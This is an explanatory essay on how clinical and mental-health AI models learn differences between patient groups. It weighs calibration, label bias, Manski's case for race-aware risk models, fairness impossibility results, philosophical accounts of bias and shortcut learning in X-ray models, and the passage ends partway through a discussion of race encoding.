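# Expertise or error: how to judge the group differences that clinical and mental-health AI learns

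## What bias means in a model that diagnoses

Clinical AI models use health data, such as questionnaires, doctors' notes, blood pressure readings and scans, to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or need some kind of care. Developers build most of them by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until its estimates fit the records of many past patients. A model built this way usually gives systematically different answers for different groups of patients, by age, sex or race, by the way people word their complaints, or by the hospital that treats them. Any such pattern is a learned difference. Some learned differences match what a good clinician knows, for instance that chest pain is more alarming in a man of seventy than in a girl of fifteen. Others repeat mistakes in the records. Writers use "bias" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

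### An invented example

An imaginary questionnaire for a mental illness has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80 of every 100 people with the illness score positive. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that 90 of every 100 people without the illness score negative, while the other 10 score positive by mistake. The questionnaire is given to 1,000 people from each of two groups. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the illness, is 5% in Group A and 15% in Group B.

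| Per 1,000 people | Group A (5% ill) | Group B (15% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and positive on the questionnaire | 40 | 120 |
| Well, but positive on the questionnaire | 95 | 85 |
| Chance that a person with a positive result is ill | 30% | 59% |

The same result on the same questionnaire means a 30% chance of illness in Group A and a 59% chance in Group B, and both figures are correct. A psychiatrist with long experience of both groups would also judge illness more likely in Group B, and a model that learns this difference looks expert.

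A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 8, because 80% of ill people score positive and 10% of well people do. Odds of 5 to 95 in Group A become 40 to 95, and odds of 15 to 85 in Group B become 120 to 85. Because of its higher base rate, Group B starts with odds about 3.4 times as high as Group A's, and that ratio stays the same between members of the two groups who give the same answers.

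Now suppose that the illness is equally common in both groups, at 5%, and that Group B's recorded rate is 15% because clinicians have for years overdiagnosed it there, as researchers have long suspected of schizophrenia in Black Americans. A model that takes the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity from the manual and the base rates from the records will again compute 59%, but the right answer is now 30%. The inputs and arithmetic are the same as before, yet the model now overstates the probability of illness for every member of Group B who scores positive.

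A model that learned everything from the records, including how much weight to give the questionnaire, would instead make its largest error among people with negative results. Suppose the surplus diagnoses had gone to healthy people regardless of their answers. In Group B, 50 of the 135 people with a positive result would then have a diagnosis, or 37%. So would 100 of the 865 with a negative result, about 12%, when only about 1% of them are ill. A careful statistician might notice that the questionnaire seems to miss two thirds of the diagnosed patients in Group B. But she could just as well conclude that the questionnaire works badly in that group and discard it, when the diagnoses were at fault.

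The target is what a model's users understand it to predict, which in this example is whether the person is ill. The label is the recorded value used in place of the target in training and testing, which here is whether a clinician wrote the diagnosis down. The labels match the target in the first version of the example, but in the second they differ from it for one group only.

### How a model learns a difference, even without the group

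Training starts from more or less arbitrary estimates. For each past patient, the program compares its estimate with the label, computes a penalty, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. A common penalty is −log *p* when the label is "ill" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "well", where *p* is the estimated probability of the label "ill". Suppose a share *q* of the patients who look identical to the model are labelled "ill". Their average penalty is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 15 in 100 such patients carry the diagnosis, training moves the estimate toward 15%. Because the formula uses the label and not whether the patient is actually ill, a rise in the share of a group labelled "ill" raises the estimate by the same amount whether it comes from illness or from the habits of the group's doctors.

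Deleting the group from the inputs does not reliably prevent this. Anything more common in Group B, such as a turn of phrase, a postcode or a referral from a particular clinic, now predicts the label a little, and using it lowers the penalty. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and Cato (2022) stripped clinical notes of explicit indicators of race. Models could still identify patients' self-reported race from the redacted notes, but human experts could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions.

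Models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from data other than wording. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can do this from the values of vital signs alone. Models can also detect self-reported race from medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that this ability carried over between hospitals and types of scan. Body build and the mix of diseases did not explain it on their own, and the researchers could not identify any specific image feature that did.

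In mental health the cues are often obvious. *Can AI Relate* (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to guess the demographic attributes of people posting about their troubles online, and GPT-4 took the phrase "my bf" as a sign that the writer was female. In most of its disagreements with a human annotator, the annotator had declined to guess and GPT-4 had made an assumption. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) found that notes in children's records differed between girls and boys in vocabulary and information density. A model used to detect anxiety can wrongly rely on these differences, including gendered words.

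A model may be able to infer a patient's group without relying on it for diagnosis. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue slides, describes information that a model can recover as potentially available to it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which chest X-ray models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as much as a baseline model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. We would expect them to encode race more strongly if learning to diagnose had taught them to rely on it. However, when Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, removed age and sex information from the image features of six models, disease detection got worse in all twelve settings. A loss like that can mean that the model used a shortcut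 (a cue that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease) or that the disease really does resemble ageing.

When groups get different results, the difference often looks like the constant shift in the invented example. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals. Within each race group, they measured how well each model ranked images with a finding above images without it, and no model showed a statistically significant race difference in either hospital. They also counted false alarms at a cut-off shared by all groups. Here 107 of the 117 models differed significantly by race in one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and 54 differed in the other, with a median of 6. Raising every score in a group by the same amount produces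 this pattern, because it adds false alarms without changing the ranking within the group. The pattern appeared even when the component that turns images into numbers had random, untrained settings, so what that component learned in earlier training cannot be the only source. Neither measure shows whether the shift is justified for any group.

### Why no model can learn without assumptions

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a model that learns from data without any added assumptions is impossible, or at least useless.

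For example, suppose a questionnaire has three yes-or-no questions, so eight patterns of answers are possible. A diagnostic rule labels each pattern "ill" or "well", which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training data cover labelled patients with only six of the patterns, four rules fit the data, because each of the other two patterns can be labelled either way. For a new patient with one of those two patterns, two of the four rules give "ill" and two give "well". More patients with the six familiar patterns will never break the tie, and the same tie arises with three hundred questions.

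Mitchell used the word "bias" for any ground for preferring one rule to another besides agreement with the training cases. Examples include a preference for simple rules, the assumption that patients with similar answers have similar illnesses, and the assumption that belonging to Group B multiplies the odds of illness by the same factor whatever the patient's answers. That last assumption lets a model estimate the risk for a kind of Group B patient who is rare in its training data, but it will mislead if the illness takes a different form in Group B. An algorithm without any such assumption could make no useful predictions about new data (Johnson 2024, *Varieties of Bias*), so a diagnostic model needs some bias of this kind.

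### Two philosophical accounts of bias

The philosophers Louise Antony and Gabbrielle Johnson have extended this neutral sense to bias in general. On their functional account, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Antony's *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022) starts with a bent coin, which lands more often on one side. A stage magician may use the coin to entertain an audience, but it is objectionable to use it to bet against people who believe it is fair.

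Johnson's main example comes from vision. Many scenes could produce the same flat image on the retina, and the visual system picks one by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption works well on the surface of the Earth, but it would make bumps look like hollows to a deep-sea creature whose surroundings are lit from below. Antony concludes that the same mental habits can produce good or bad biases, depending on the environment where people use them.

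Because the account defines bias by what it does, people and programs that work in very different ways can have the same bias. Johnson imagines Mary, who applies to graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator rejects her because he has a theory about women, another because of an unease he cannot put into words, and a program called MatGPT because of what it learned from the records of past students. In all three cases, Mary is judged unsuitable because she is a woman. Another evaluator looks only at test scores and avoids any information about gender. Johnson argues that his method can still have the same bias if women score lower because of unequal access to test preparation. This evaluator closely resembles a model trained on notes with every mention of race removed.

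The functional account, applied to the invented example, singles out the model's assumption that a recorded diagnosis means the patient is ill. The model relies on this assumption in both versions of the example. The assumption helps where the records are accurate and does harm where clinicians overdiagnosed, so inspecting the model alone could not show which case applied. Antony adds that some generalisations about groups are true only because injustice has made them true, and that people who offer them as explanations suggest that the trait belongs to the group's nature. In medicine, too, if Group B really did have a base rate of 15% because of poverty or mistreatment, a model could get the number right while its users wrongly concluded that the illness was part of the group's nature.

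Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) makes fault part of the definition of bias. On his norm-theoretic account, an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, meaning a standard that really binds us and is more than a custom or a statistical average. The model in the second version of the example is biased because it departs from the truth in one direction for one group. In the first version it departs from no norm of accuracy, so anyone who still calls it biased must have another norm in mind. Kelly's account explains well why people keep repeating the same arguments about bias, since each side judges the other by the standard it believes is correct.

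Critics have looked for systematic departures that nobody would call bias. Johnson gives the example of a speaker who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle". A reviewer of Kelly's book describes a basketball referee who calls a foul on the attacker whenever two players collide, even when the defender stepped in the way. The referee breaks the rules in a regular pattern, but equally for both teams, and most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. Kelly defends his account as an explication, a sharpened concept that keeps what matters for theory and may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answered that regular errors of logic would also count as bias on this account, and that these are hardly marginal.

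The referee example matters less for diagnostic models than it seems to, because a learned difference is by definition a difference between groups of patients, so even-handed incompetence is not at issue. Another of the reviewer's objections is more serious. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth were misled by their evidence, but they were not biased, because their beliefs fitted that evidence. A model trained on overdiagnosed records is in much the same position, since it fits its evidence perfectly. Only the records are at fault if the norm is fidelity to the evidence, but the model is also at fault if the norm is truth. A patient with a wrong 59% on her file has good reason to prefer the norm of truth, but Kelly's definition does not specify which norm to use.

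The two camps also disagree about what "bias" means. Kelly allows a second, neutral sense of the word for things like bent coins, and uses it to answer some of the counterexamples. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction does not answer them and doubts that the neutral sense exists. If Berker is right, that also undermines Antony and Johnson, whose whole account depends on a neutral sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), disputes the idea that every neutral use of the word is a misuse. Against Johnson, it argues that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as gaps in the evidence. That seems fair, since a doctor who dismisses a clearly abnormal test because the patient is young and female has all the evidence needed.

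### Naming the standard

We don't have to settle the dispute over the word "bias", because on each account, anyone who calls a learned difference an error has to name the standard it breaks. Johnson grants that the neutral account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, and Kelly's account leaves the norm unspecified. Four standards recur in clinical AI, and they can lead to different conclusions even in the easy version of the example, in which 15% of Group B really are ill.

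There are several standards for judging whether a group difference learned by a model is sound. One is accuracy, which asks whether estimates that include the difference match the facts about patients better than estimates that leave it out. Another is cause, which counts a difference as knowledge only if it comes from the disease itself and would persist if the hospital, scanner or record-keeping changed. Those who put equal treatment first hold that two patients with the same findings must get the same answer, whatever groups they belong to. Others rely on expert judgement and accept a difference if experienced clinicians who knew the case would make it themselves.

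## The view that predictive accuracy decides

People who judge models by accuracy count a learned difference as expertise if using it brings predicted risk closer to actual risk, and so improves decisions for the patients concerned. They accept the difference whether it comes from genes, diet, poverty or polluted air. They don't require an experienced clinician to agree with it, since a statistical formula may do better than the clinician. This view is appealing because it keeps attention on what happens to patients. A wrong estimate harms a particular person, such as a woman who misses a test she needed or a man who takes a drug for years without benefit. Leaving a patient's group out of a model causes the same kind of harm if it makes the estimates worse, however good the motive.

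Most of the argument has been about race in the United States, where medical societies have begun removing race from their risk calculators. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes this change in heart disease calculators.

### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10 of every 100 people given a risk of 10% have the disease. It is calibrated by group if this also holds within each group. A model can be calibrated overall but not by group. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% to 500 people from each of two groups, and 25 people in the first group and 75 in the second have the disease. Overall, 100 of the 1,000 people have it, as predicted, but the rates are 5% in the first group and 15% in the second, so the model overestimates the risk for the first group and underestimates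 it for the second.

Screening for type 2 diabetes is a similar case. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained two models on about 18,000 adults from a US national health survey. Everyone in the survey had a blood test, so the data include undiagnosed diabetes. One model used only age and body mass index (weight relative to height), and the other also used race and ethnicity. Patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Below that, the cost and trouble of a test outweigh the expected benefit of finding a case early.

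For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimates a diabetes risk of about 1.15%, which is too low to recommend screening. But the observed rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%, so this patient should be screened. For a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, the model estimates a risk of 1.9%, which is high enough to recommend screening, although only 1.3% of similar patients have diabetes. The race-aware model leads to the right decision for both patients.

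The race-blind model makes these errors because it uses only age and body mass index. Its best estimate for each combination of the two is the average diabetes rate among everyone who has it, which is too low for groups with more diabetes and too high for groups with less. In the survey data, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a test that would leave them worse off on balance.

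In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) added sex, waist size, family history, income, health insurance and several other facts about each patient to the race-blind model, but the miscalibration remained.

### Manski's argument

The economist Charles Manski turns this kind of example into a general argument in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), concluding that ignoring race would harm patients of all races.

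1. A clinician should choose the treatment with the best expected result for the patient, counting both benefits and harms.
2. The clinician always uses certain facts, *x*, such as age and blood pressure, and could also use another fact, *z*, such as race. She knows the true probability of illness given *x* alone, and also given *x* and *z* together.
3. The probability given *x* alone is an average over the races. A clinician who relies on it gives all patients with the same *x* the treatment that is best for them on average.
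4. If that treatment is also the best one for each race, knowing *z* changes nothing. If it is the wrong one for some race, a clinician who knows *z* can switch those patients to a better treatment and leave everyone else's as it was.
5. Using race therefore never lowers the expected well-being of any group, and it raises well-being wherever it changes the best decision.

The same reasoning applies to any fact that helps to predict illness, not only race. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) give a formal proof and show that the gain equals the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by the average benefit of the change to those patients.

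"Patients of all races" slightly overstates the proof, which shows that no group loses but not how much each gains. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, if a screening test costs $100, the race-aware model is worth about $7.70 per Asian person, $1.60 per White person, and four or five cents per Hispanic or Black person.

The argument also depends on several assumptions. One patient's treatment must not affect another's, so the argument does not cover infectious disease or the allocation of scarce organs. The recorded outcome must be the illness itself. Most importantly, the probabilities must be accurate, and for some groups they may not be. *Association of Race With Lung Cancer Risk Among Adults* compared the scores from a lung cancer risk model with the cancers that screening found at a single centre. Higher scores were associated with cancer in White patients, but most of the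 African American patients with cancer had scores in the lower half. Existing models were developed from trials in which 5% or fewer of the participants were African American. Manski's proof assumes a well-informed clinician, and a clinician who trusts such a model is not well informed, whether or not the model includes race.

Manski answers four common objections. Critics say that race is a social category with no biological basis, and he replies that this makes no difference to prediction. Doctors ask whether a woman's mother or sister had breast cancer, for example, and the answer helps predict her risk whether relatives share that risk through their genes or their surroundings. When critics demand a causal mechanism, he replies that risk assessment needs only a statistical association. He rejects the charge that racial adjustments widen inequality, arguing that a clinician who does the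 best for each patient already treats patients fairly. He understands why some patients take offence at the use of race, given American history, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to give up accuracy for that reason.

His answer about inequality is the weakest of these because it assumes that clinicians do what is best for each patient. Briggs, a critic whom Manski and colleagues quote, doubts that racial data and medicine's use of them are free enough from bias to make that possible.

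Other critics object to the categories. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, the Harvard historian of medicine David Jones asks whether Barack Obama, whose mother was White, should get the same adjustment as someone with two Black parents. Jones thinks the basic mistake is the simple-minded application of population data to an individual. But a race-blind model also applies population data to individuals, and it uses a cruder population. Jessica Cerdeña asks a question in the same article that is harder to answer, which is how the clinician is supposed to establish a patient's race. If a model learned from self-reported race and a clinic enters a receptionist's guess, the model's estimates may not be accurate there.

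Manski himself sees race as a stopgap that better measures of genes and environment could replace, perhaps in twenty years. Jones replies that people have been promising this for twenty years.

### When the same record means less in one group

Race can also improve a prediction by correcting for bad data. Doctors ask about family history when they assess colorectal cancer risk, but the answers are less complete for some groups. "No family history" may mean that no relative had the disease, that the patient doesn't know, or that nobody asked.

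Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). But they were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but made almost no difference among Black participants (a factor of 0.98).

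A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, here a factor of 1.26, which is too low for White patients and too high for Black patients. It also treats having no recorded family history as equally reassuring in both groups, although among people who reported none, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer that White participants had. When the researchers added race to the model, its estimates became better calibrated for both groups. Black people went from 66% to 74% of the half of participants with the higher predicted risk, so a clinic that invited that half for screening would have invited more Black people.

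The model's ranking of patients hardly improved. The chance that it scored a random Black participant who developed cancer above one who didn't develop it rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. Most of the benefit came from correcting the general level of risk in each group. The chest X-ray models described earlier also differed between groups in level and hardly at all in ranking. Nothing showed which level was right for those models, whereas the cancer records show it here.

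Race need not stand for anything biological in this model, since part of what it adds is information about how far to trust the family history a patient reports on a form. Zink and colleagues checked other explanations, such as income, education, insurance and missed cancers, and the difference in the predictive value of family history remained. They acknowledge that better records would be a better remedy, but a clinic has to work with the records it has.

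Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, built four models for 4,230 patients and also found that including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients. More accurate risk estimates can also reduce inequality between groups. US guidelines for lung cancer screening select people by fixed rules about age and smoking. *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a study of 105,261 people with a smoking history, measured how many people in each group qualify relative to the number who get lung cancer. Under the fixed rules, this ratio was 53% lower for African Americans than for White people. Selecting people by their individual risk narrowed the gap.

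### How much patients gain

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, tested how much harm race-blind models do for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They used data from the same national health survey and from a large lung-screening trial. For each disease, they took a recommended race-aware model and made a race-blind version by averaging its predictions over the races. They assumed that the race-aware model was correct, so the comparison shows what patients would lose under the race-blind version if that assumption held.

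As expected, the race-blind versions were badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer for Black people and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. But the effect on patients was small. In the table, one unit of benefit is the good done by treating or screening one person who has the disease or will develop it.

| | Heart disease (statins) | Breast cancer (preventive drugs) | Lung cancer (CT scan) |
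|---|---|---|---|
| Risk above which doctors recommend it | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| People who get the same advice from both models | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the race-blind model over doing nothing, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Including race changes almost everyone's estimate, but someone whose estimate moves from 20% to 25% gets the same prescription. Advice changes only for people whose estimates with and without race fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, and few people are that close to it.

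Those few also gain little, because doctors set the threshold where the benefits and harms of treatment balance. A patient exactly at the threshold therefore has nothing to gain or lose from treatment. In the units of the table, a patient with risk *r* gains *r* − *t* from treatment, where *t* is the threshold. Someone with an 8.5% risk of heart disease gains 0.085 − 0.075 = 0.01 units from statins. If race changes the advice for 2% of people, and each of them gains 0.01 units on average, the total is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 units per 10,000 people. This is the figure the study found for heart disease, and it is small because both factors in Manski's formula are small.

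In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, a detected case is valued at 70 times the cost of a test. If a test costs $100, testing the Asian patient, who has a 2% risk, brings an expected benefit of 0.02 × $7,000 = $140, for a net gain of $40. Not testing the White patient, who has a 1.3% risk, saves a net $9. A patient with a 10% risk would gain $600 from a test, but would be tested under either model.

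The result changes when treatment is scarce. If there are only enough statins for the quarter of people at highest risk, the cut-off rises to about 12%, and patients just below it miss out on a large benefit. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would then bring Black patients about 80 extra units per 10,000 people. Even when treatment is plentiful, small gains per person add up over a country of hundreds of millions.

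Better estimates also don't help patients unless someone acts on them. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* (2024) uses records from 574,194 patients to describe what happened when Stanford's hospitals adopted a kidney equation without race. Black patients' estimated kidney function fell, which moved them into more severe stages of disease, but referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change meaningfully.

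These findings weaken the practical case for including race more than the theoretical one. Manski is still right that accurate information cannot hurt a patient whose doctor uses it well. But if the benefit is worth only a few cents or dollars per person, a modest loss of trust in doctors could outweigh it, as Coots and colleagues accept in their diabetes study. A chart of miscalibration doesn't show how many decisions a learned difference improves or by how much, so supporters of the accuracy view should ask about both.

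### The objection from unequal error rates

A calibrated model can still make very different mistakes in different groups. Suppose a score has only two levels, 10% and 40%, and is calibrated in both groups. Doctors treat everyone who scores 40%, which is 20% of people in Group A and 60% in Group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 40%, and ill | 80 | 240 |
| At 40%, but healthy | 120 | 360 |
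| At 10%, but ill | 80 | 40 |
| At 10%, and healthy | 720 | 360 |
| Healthy people who get treated | 120 of 840 (14%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| Ill people who go untreated | 80 of 160 (50%) | 40 of 280 (14%) |

A healthy person in Group B is three and a half times as likely to get needless treatment as a healthy person in Group A, while an ill person in Group A is three and a half times as likely to go without treatment as an ill person in Group B. Both would probably object, even if they knew the score was calibrated. The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics pointed to unequal error rates between Black and White defendants, and its defenders answered that the scores were calibrated for both.

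Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Ill people have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. In the example, the base rate is 16% in Group A and 28% in Group B. Healthy people's scores average 14% in Group A and 25% in Group B, and ill people's scores average 25% and 36%, respectively.

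To prove this, let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its ill members and *x* the average score of its healthy members. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is also the same, so the base rates must be equal. The one exception is *y* = 1, which makes the division impossible. In that case *x* must be 0, and the score is a perfect predictor.

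This result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a doctor's judgement as much as to a program's. Relaxing the three conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a score can nearly meet them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

The theorem applies to scores, which leaves some flexibility in how decisions are made from them. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) keeps the score calibrated, separately equalises the error rates of the resulting decisions across groups, and applies this method to COMPAS. But when applying a single threshold to the best risk estimates produces unequal error rates, equalising them means changing the decision for some patients.

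In reply, defenders of accuracy such as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they will differ between groups even if every individual estimate is right. In the example, to reduce needless treatment in Group B from 50% to 14%, doctors would have to refuse treatment to about 429 of the 600 people at the upper level, including about 171 who are ill. People in Group A with the same risk would still get treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead give similar treatment to people at similar risk.

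In the diabetes data, screening with the single threshold of 1.5% misses 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate that both miss rates would be 0.7% if White patients were tested above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. White patients would then have more pointless tests, while Asian patients with a risk of 2% would go without a useful one.

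Results from a urinary infection calculator for young children also suggest that equal error rates are a poor guide to patients' interests. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared a version that used race with a later version that replaced race with the history of infection and the length of the fever. The later version came closer to detecting infections equally often in Black children and other children. It also changed the advice on whether to take a urine sample by catheter for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. But the expected outcomes were practically the same, at 0.9504 and 0.9499 on a scale based on the costs of care. This result gives little support to Manski's view either, since removing race did no measurable harm once the developers had added two other useful predictors.

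The reply in defence of accuracy is convincing about thresholds, but it overstates what calibration guarantees. In the two-level example, a model that used only group membership could give everyone in Group A a risk of 16% and everyone in Group B a risk of 28%, and it would be perfectly calibrated by group. With a treatment threshold of 20%, doctors would treat all of Group B and none of Group A. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history. They therefore ask for the most accurate possible estimate for each person, and calibration is only part of that.

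This matters most for groups about which a model has little information. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) calculate that a lung cancer model with a 2% threshold would miss 44% of Hispanic people with the disease but only 10% of Black people with it. The model would miss these people because the information it had put their risk below 2%. Coots and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold for Hispanic people would send many at low risk for scans, but the gap is a good reason to look for further signs of risk in that group.

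### Accuracy depends on the label

The more basic objection is that researchers can measure accuracy only against a label, which may be wrong more often for one group than for another. Manski and colleagues openly assume that this problem does not arise. Coots and colleagues warn that if a difference between groups comes from the way doctors diagnose, a race-aware model may make the errors worse.

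The diabetes example works well because the survey gave everyone a blood test. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also trained a model on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes, as a developer using most hospital records would have to do. The model's inputs included each patient's race and ethnicity, but it still underestimated the true risk in every group. It did so most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, possibly because they have less access to doctors who could diagnose them. Someone with only the doctors' diagnoses to check the model against could have found it well calibrated.

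The label a model learns to predict may itself be a clinician's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* looked at models that predict whether an emergency department will admit a patient. In these models, race probably stands in for social conditions that affect both the patient's state on arrival and the clinicians' decision, and the label doesn't separate these two effects.

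Psychiatry has no blood test for most of its diagnoses, so a model may be checked against the same records it learned from. The model in the previous section learned only from records in which one group was overdiagnosed. Checked against those records, it is perfectly calibrated by group, and a model that gave the true risks would seem to underestimate them in the overdiagnosed group.

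## The view that the difference must come from the disease itself

People who judge models by cause count a learned difference between groups as expertise only if it follows from how the disease arises or shows itself. Such a difference should still hold when the hospital, scanner or population changes. Accuracy alone can't show this, because developers can measure it only on the patients they already have, and a model that is accurate for every group in those records can still fail in the next hospital. A difference by age counts as expertise for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that becomes much more common as people grow older. A difference based on the lettering that one hospital prints on its X-rays does not, however well the lettering predicts pneumonia there.

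### Accurate but not projectable

An argument by the philosopher Jessie Munton supports this view. In *Beyond accuracy* (2019), she distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is whether people can safely extend it to new cases. She argues that anyone who believes a statistic also makes an assumption, usually unspoken, about the circumstances in which it holds. If that assumption is wrong, the person will keep drawing wrong conclusions from a correct figure. Munton treats this as a flaw in the belief itself, and it can affect harmless generalisations as well as offensive ones.

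Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* illustrates the point with dogs. A friend asks whether to have her Dalmatian spayed. You find statistics showing that almost all Dalmatians are infertile, and tell her not to bother. But those Dalmatians are infertile because their owners had them spayed, so the figure doesn't apply to a dog that still has its ovaries. Medical records are misleading in the same way wherever treatment changes the outcome. One well-known model learned from such records that asthma protects people with pneumonia.

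The invented questionnaire can fail this way too. Suppose that 15% of Group B really are ill in the city where the developers collected their data, because of overcrowded housing there. A clinic then buys the model for use in a town where both groups live in similar housing and have the same 5% base rate. Although the records and the arithmetic were correct, the model still gives Group B patients who test positive a 59% chance of illness, when the right figure is 30%.

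If the new clinic has a trustworthy label and enough patients from Group B, it should check the model's calibration and correct it, as a defender of accuracy would advise. But the clinic would learn of the problem only after using the model for a while. Someone who knew why the rate was 15% could have warned it beforehand.

In *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*, Emerick and Hildebrand argue that we aren't justified in projecting a pattern about a social group onto new cases until we can explain why it holds and have reason to think that similar conditions apply to those cases. They compare two predictions. One is that the next piece of copper will expand when heated, because all earlier pieces did. The other is that the next man to enter a room will be a third son, because all the men already there are. Both patterns have held in every case so far, but only the first supports a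 good prediction, because laws of nature explain why copper expands and nothing explains why all the men in the room are third sons.

Munton argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that fitting our beliefs closely to the evidence may help us know the actual world but make it harder to learn how things could be. She thinks this can make some neglect of demographic base rates reasonable. The argument seems stronger for someone designing a policy than for a doctor, because the doctor's patient is ill or well under today's conditions.

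### Cues that have nothing to do with the disease

Between about 2018 and 2020, researchers documented several diagnostic models that had learned shortcuts. Some used the markings on chest X-rays, which can reveal where an image was taken and so how common pneumonia is there. Skin cancer models reacted to the ink that surgeons put around a suspicious mole, and a ruler beside the mole can mislead a model in the same way. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text markers, surgical ink, scanner type and chest drains among the known shortcuts.

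A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let air out after a lung has collapsed. An X-ray that shows a drain very probably comes from a patient with a collapsed lung, so a model that detects drains will score well on hospital records. But patients with drains have already been diagnosed, and the model will do worst on untreated patients, who are the only ones it could help.

Age, sex and race are harder to judge than a drain, which is clearly not a symptom once someone points it out. They may be linked to the disease, and a radiologist may be unable to see them in the image.

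### Race in X-rays

The researchers who found that networks can recognise self-reported race in medical images could not identify the feature responsible, and later work suggests there isn't just one. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes research in which a model identified race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, without any of the anatomy. The angle from which the technician took the image also contributes a lot.

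The race-recognition researchers also tested networks trained only to find disease. They found these networks contained information about race, and concluded that such networks were likely to use it in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the test.

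A deep network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and its final layer weighs them to produce a diagnosis. To look for race, the researchers froze the rest of the network and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race from the same features. But the new layer learns its own weights, so it may rely on features that the diagnostic layer does not use. For example, a network that sorts blocks by colour may also record their outlines. Someone could then train a new layer to recognise triangles, even though the original layer never used shape.

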